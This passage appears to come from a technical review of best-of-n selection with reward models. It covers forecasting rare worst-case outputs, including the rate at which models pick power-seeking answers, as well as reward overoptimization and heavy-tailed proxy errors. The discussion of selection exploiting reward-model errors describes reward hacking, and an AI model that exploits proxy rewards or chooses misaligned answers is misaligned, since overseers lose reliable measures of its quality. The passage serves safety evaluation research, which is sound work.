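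They rescaled p to −log(−log p), which increases with p, and assumed that the new score has an exponential upper tail. Such a tail is a straight line when the score is plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries above it, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For example, if the worst query in 100 has p = 10^(−6) and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10^(−4), the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives about 10^(−2.7) for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

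The main test covered four Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. On average they missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a Gaussian fitted to all the rescaled scores. With 1,000 queries the average miss was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders at every target size, so sample size mattered more than how far the forecasts extrapolated. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

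In a second test, the score was the probability that a model with a given system prompt picks a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in that probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the Gaussian fit. With averaging over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

The Gaussian fit underestimated the risk 72% of the time, so here the real tail was heavier than the fitted Gaussian, the opposite of what Jacobson and colleagues found for reward scores. The straight-line method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. It forecasts the characteristic largest value b, which the true maximum should exceed about 63% of the time, so the line probably rose too steeply. In a related experiment on choosing between two models to generate attacks, Jones and colleagues saw a slight overestimate that grew with the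 length of the forecast.

A Gaussian tail would produce that pattern. One draw in 100 exceeds the mean by more than 2.33σ, and one in 1,000 by more than 3.09σ. A straight line through those points, plotted against log n, reaches 4.62σ at one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26σ.

### Components too rare for the sample

All these methods assume that the highest scores in the sample follow the same pattern as the higher scores that a larger sample would contain. Suppose that 0.1% of responses contain a phrase that the reward model badly overrates and score 8, while the rest follow a standard Gaussian. When a fraction d of responses are overrated in this way, n draws include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n, so a sample of 100 contains none 90% of the time. From such a sample, a Gaussian tail fit forecasts a maximum of about 3.2 for n = 1,000, where the true expected maximum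 is 6.3. If the sample does contain one, the same fit forecasts about 9. With 65 completions, as in the search by Li and colleagues, the chance of including one is 6%.

If m draws show nothing unusual, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only components with probability above about 3/m. Gui and colleagues prove a matching result for true reward. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top fraction d of responses, the average true reward of their winners differs by at most 1 − (1 − d)^n times the range of true reward. The difference is negligible until n approaches 1/d. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve of true reward to n larger than the pool. In one of their simulations, the winner's true reward was still rising at n = 512, the largest n they ran, even though it must eventually fall.

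That advice seems too strict for proxy reward. Extrapolating by a factor of ten from several thousand scores is reasonable when the tail looks regular, as long as one refits when the new scores arrive. Extrapolating from 65 scores to a thousand is closer to a guess.

### Pooled prompts

Fitting a tail to one prompt takes many responses to that prompt. Pooling scores from many prompts reduces the number needed from each, but it makes the tail look heavier than it is for any of them. Suppose half the prompts have Gaussian scores with σ = 0.5 and the other half with σ = 1.5, all with mean 0. Best-of-1,000 then scores 3.24 on average over the prompts, but 1,000 draws from the pooled scores have an expected maximum of 4.55, because nearly all the high scores come from the second group.

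In the pooled scores, one draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for a Gaussian. A wider range of spreads can distort the tail much more. If the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution, the pooled scores exactly follow a Student t-distribution, which has a power-law tail even though each prompt's scores are Gaussian.

Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation before pooling removes most of the problem, provided each prompt has enough responses to estimate that standard deviation. In a safer form of pooling, Jacobson and colleagues fit each prompt separately, then use other prompts to learn how far off such fits tend to be and correct for it.

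### Correlated responses and the effective n

The forecasts also assume that the n future draws are independent. If responses come in groups of four near-copies, 64 responses are equivalent to 16 independent ones, and for Gaussian scores the expected gain is 1.77σ instead of 2.34σ. When every pair of scores has the same correlation, the equivalent number of independent draws grows more slowly than n. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 draws give the same expected gain as about 55 independent ones, and 10,000 give the same as about 190.

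Some methods produce correlated responses by design. QAlign, which Faria and Smith propose as an alternative to best-of-n, produces each new answer by keeping a random-length opening of the current one, half of it on average, and regenerating the rest. In the search by Li and colleagues, completions of a single opening are independent draws for that opening, but they miss the variation between openings. In their simplified model, where rewards vary as much between openings as within one, the spread for the prompt is √2 times the spread for one opening, so a forecast for the prompt from one opening's completions would understate the gain by about 30%.

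Correlation within the sample also makes the forecast less certain. If 100 scores come from 25 groups of near-copies, the top ten probably represent only three groups, and the forecast is about as uncertain as one from three scores. The remedy is to keep only each group's best score and count the group as one draw, both in the sample and in n, as Wang and colleagues did with their teams of agents. Rounding can also produce identical scores. Jacobson and colleagues found that only 6 to 40% of the 960 scores per prompt were distinct, depending on the models, because the software stored them in a low-precision number format. This barely changed the winner's average percentile, but it could distort a fit to the ten highest scores, which depends on the gaps between them, because some of those gaps may be rounding steps.

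## What the highest score says about true reward

The highest score grows with n regardless of the reward model's errors, but the true reward of the winning response may grow, level off or fall. Which of these happens depends on how those errors are distributed, and above all on how often bad responses are scored far too high.

### Dividing a high score between quality and error

Suppose each score is S = R + ε, where R is the response's true reward and ε is an independent error with mean 0. If both are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_ε, the average true reward of responses that score s is

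E[R | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) · σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_ε²)

Selection depends only on the scores, so the formula also holds for the highest-scoring sample. On average, the amount by which its score exceeds the mean is split between true reward and error in proportion to their variances, and both parts grow like the square root of log n. In the table, σ_R = 1.

| σ_ε | Share of the lead that is true reward | Gain in score, n = 64 | Gain in true reward, n = 64 | Gain in true reward, n = 1,000 |
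|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.24 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

The noisiest reward model produces the highest winning score, but the response it selects has a lower true reward than those selected by the other models, so comparing winning scores is a poor way to choose a reward model.

Gao and colleagues derive the same split and call the lost share "regressional Goodhart". If it were the only problem, true reward would rise with the score at every n. In their best-of-n experiments, the gold score instead rose and then fell along the curve already given, with d = √KL:

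d · (α − β·d)

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaked at 4 nats (n of about 150) would return to its starting score at 16 nats (n of about 24 million). Beyond that the formula falls without limit, so it must eventually fail if the true reward has a minimum.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of α to how the proxy's variance splits between true reward and noise. It attributes β mostly to responses unlike those the proxy saw in training, for which the proxy's scores are less reliable. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With a base policy five times as large, true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

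### Three shapes of error

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline in true reward that they measured, but the fit does not explain the decline. Gui and colleagues give conditions under which true reward must turn down. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the score distribution. The winner's expected true reward is then the integral of Q(u) · n·u^(n−1), where n·u^(n−1) is the same weight used for the expected maximum score. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, this expected reward cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the winner's expected true reward either does the same or only falls, and the best n is the first at which one more draw does not increase it.

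The shape of Q near the top depends on the error. Take a true reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, and let p be the density of the error. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds(correct | score s) = log-odds(correct) + log p(s − 1) − log p(s)

A correct response needs an error of s − 1 to reach score s, and an incorrect one needs an error of s. Together, the last two terms measure how much more likely the smaller error is, and they equal the average downward slope of log p between s − 1 and s. This slope grows linearly with s for a Gaussian error, is constant for a Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, and shrinks to zero for a power law or a lognormal. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is correct, assuming half of all responses are correct.

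| Score | Gaussian error, σ = 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law errors, a score of 100 is almost certainly due to a huge error, and an error of 100 is hardly less likely than one of 99. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the response is correct.

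Gui and colleagues extend this to any bounded true reward. With Gaussian errors, the selected response's true reward approaches the maximum possible value as n grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the mean and that maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, such as power-law or lognormal ones, it returns to the mean of the base policy. Mixing a small share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones has the same effect for large n, although a small sample may contain no heavy-tailed errors.

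This result requires true reward to be bounded. If R and ε followed the same distribution, each would account for half of the winner's lead on average, however heavy the tails. The problem arises when the error has a heavier tail than true reward.

Convergence to each limit can be slow. With Gaussian errors and a true reward of 0 or 1, the winner's failure rate shrinks roughly like e^(−√(2 log n)/σ), slower than any power of n. With Student t errors, the remaining gain shrinks like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. For ν = 3 and half of responses correct, the best n is 11, but the winner is still correct about 58% of the time at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. The best n is 5 for ν = 1 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best n, which is determined by the tail index. The size of the errors mainly affects how often the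 winner is correct at that n.

If the downward slope of log p never decreases as the error grows, another draw never lowers expected true reward, whatever the distribution of R. If that slope decreases anywhere, Q falls over part of its range for some pass-or-fail task.

### When bad responses get noisier scores

These results assume that errors have the same distribution for good and bad responses. Without that assumption, a higher score can make a response less likely to be correct, even when errors are Gaussian. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and scores are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4 for incorrect ones. A response that scores 2 then has a 70% chance of being correct, but the chance falls to 48% at a score of 4 and 5% at a score of 6.

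In the log-density of a Gaussian, the term −s²/(2σ²) grows in magnitude with the square of the score s, while the term containing the mean grows only in proportion to s. At high enough scores, a difference in spread therefore outweighs any difference in means. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the winner's true reward tends to the reward level with the noisiest scores. If that is the worst level, best-of-n for large n gives a lower true reward on average than a random pick.

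### Simulated and real candidate pools

To test the theory, Gui and colleagues simulated 162 combinations of three true-reward distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. They used 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination. In the 54 combinations with uniformly distributed true reward, the average true reward of the highest-scoring candidate never declined up to n = 512 when errors were Gaussian or Laplace. It did decline, at all six correlations, when errors followed a Student t distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the decline lies far beyond 512 draws, so the simulation showed only a rise.

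A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss by n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. In 12 further simulations with Gaussian errors, true reward rose throughout when errors were larger for good responses. Of the six simulations with larger errors for bad responses, true reward declined in four, and in one of those it fell below that of a random pick. All these simulations were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they check the mathematics and the speed of the effect but provide little evidence about real reward models.

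A test of thirteen real reward models used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, academic multiple choice, instruction following and Python programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming.

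In those six, accuracy at n = 32 was between 4 and 17 percentage points below its level at the best n, though two of the losses were too small to be statistically clear. Starling 7B was one of the models that failed, even though Kwa and colleagues had judged its scores light-tailed on ordinary text. On programming problems, the response it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick, so a light-tailed score distribution does not rule out failure. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the upper scores predicted the failures worse than chance.

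The incorrect programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had a documentation string and explanatory text around the code, but they contained fewer examples and tests. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. With the Eurus reward model, Llama 3 8B's top-scoring responses were correct 13 percentage points more often than its average response, while Claude 3 Haiku's were correct 13 percentage points less often than its average response.

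The same paper reports one failure outside programming. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. Accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of the four when they were given both question and answer. When the researchers gave the reward model Tulu-3 only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual input format probably contributed more than the missing question.

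These failures may not be specific to the tail, because the six failing reward models ranked programming answers poorly overall. Their rank accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Over all 65 combinations, rank accuracy predicted where limiting n would help about as well as the correctness of the top eighth did. The simulations show that a reward model can fail in the tail even with a rank accuracy of 0.83, but the real pools contain no clear example of this.

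### A contest between two maxima

When each response is either correct or incorrect, best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct responses beats the highest among the incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-n by comparing these two maxima. If each response is correct with probability p, about np of the n responses are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect, and each group has its own score distribution.

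The change in accuracy from one draw to two depends on how often a correct response outscores an incorrect one. If that probability is A, and a single response is correct with probability p, the second draw changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), which is positive only when A exceeds one half. The six reward models that failed in programming fit this rule. The two with rank accuracy above 0.5 did best at n = 2, and the four below 0.5 did best at n = 1.

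For large n, the upper tails decide. If both groups have Gaussian scores, the two maxima are roughly

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) and μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n)

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. The factors p and 1 − p only shift log n by a constant, so the approximation drops them. If correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread, the wrong maximum starts lower, grows faster and eventually overtakes. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover

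n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The crossover n* is very sensitive to the difference between the spreads. When the means differ by 1, n* is about 270,000 if the spreads differ by 0.2 and about 23 if they differ by 0.4.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover rather than the exact best n. It agreed well with the best n in their simulations, but it does not always do so. In the example above, with spreads of 1 and 1.4 and half of responses correct, accuracy peaks at about 67% near n = 8, returns to 50% near n = 250, and falls to about 19% at n = 10,000. With spreads of 1 and 1.2, accuracy peaks at about 78% near n = 100, far below the formula's n* of 270,000. In both cases n* falls between the best n and the n at which the gain disappears. The true crossover comes later than n* because √(2 log n) overestimates the highest of n Gaussian scores.

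If correct responses have a larger spread of scores than wrong ones, accuracy tends to 1 as n grows. With r = σ_c/σ_w, the failure rate shrinks roughly like n^(−(r² − 1)). The Gumbel approximation replaces r² − 1 with 2(r − 1), which for r = 2 gives 2 instead of the correct 3. Best-of-n also keeps improving under heavy tails if the correct responses have the heavier tail.

### Tests with 10,000 responses per problem

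Yano and colleagues tested the idea on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the responses.

Each reward model was tested on three combinations of problem set and language model, giving 18 cases. Correct responses had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in all 18, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both conditions for an eventual decline in accuracy held about 71% of the time. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models with full accuracy tables. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192.

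Two facts help to explain this. In most of the 18 cases, the incorrect responses' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail, so part of their larger variance came from very low scores, which are not selected as the maximum. The crossover can also occur at an n too large to use in practice. For one reward model on grade-school problems, the average statistics give an n* of about 20. For another, on competition problems, the two variances are 19 and 20 and n* has at least 80 digits.

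The Gaussian assumption holds only loosely. Nine families of distributions were fitted to the scores of Pythia 12B's responses to competition mathematics problems, and each fit was tested. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen reward model, a Gaussian passed on 45% of problems for correct responses and 23% for incorrect ones. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it passed on 41% and 9%. A Gaussian with added skewness passed more often, on 41% to 65% of problems. The Gaussian fits worst for incorrect responses, whose upper tail determines when a decline begins.

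Their stopping rule needs no correctness labels. It fits two overlapping Gaussians to the scores drawn so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. It stops once n passes the estimated n*, provided the Gaussian with the lower mean has the larger spread. With a budget of 8,192 draws and the same four reward models, the rule saved 21% to 32% of the draws and changed overall accuracy by −0.1 to +0.7 percentage points. Accuracy improved more on the problems where it had declined with more draws. On those problems, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model gave 8.6% accuracy with the rule and 4.9% without it.

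The rule can start acting after 32 scores, which is early for such a sensitive formula. Even with the correct labels, 16 scores from each group would estimate the difference between spreads of 1 and 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.3. That error is too large to distinguish a difference of 0.4, which gives an n* of 23, from a difference of 0.2, which gives an n* of 270,000.

### How far the training comparisons can take selection

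A reward model's errors depend on how many human comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues varied that number and found that more data gave higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula. Aouad and colleagues propose one, using a simplified model in which a huge set of possible responses have independent Gaussian true rewards and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data contain information about at most 2pM candidates on average, and the other candidates can't be distinguished from an average response.

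Even someone who knew the compared responses' true rewards exactly could gain no more than the highest of those candidates. Together with the KL ceiling σ√(2K), this gives

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound applies to any method of selection or training. The paper also gives a procedure that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. The procedure uses all M comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing each with every other to rank them completely.

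Increasing the divergence K beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the bound, which suggests a point at which to stop optimizing. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000 comparisons, this limit is 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 draws. In the simplified model, optimizing past the limit does no harm if the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, because the selected responses' average proxy reward then equals their average true reward. True reward declines only if the proxy overrates responses for which there is little data.

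To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on their gold model's labels for 600 to 300,000 pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached and fitted it linearly against several functions of M. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the larger proxies, R² for √(log M) was 0.989 and 0.972. Replacing best-of-n with an approximation of the exponentially tilted policy hardly changed the fits.

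With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the R² for √(log M) dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40% and is nearly a straight line when plotted against log M. In tests on the individual evaluation prompts, √(log M) fit better than log M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but the tests could not distinguish them for the smallest. Because the researchers chose the best n for each proxy, the results test only the part of the formula that depends on data.

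The simplified model leaves out generalization, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third response that neither was compared with. A real reward model learns features that many responses share, so a few thousand comparisons may inform its scores for millions of unlabeled responses. The formula is therefore not a strict limit on real reward models. Its constant p, which stands in for this overlap between prompts, has no direct measurement.
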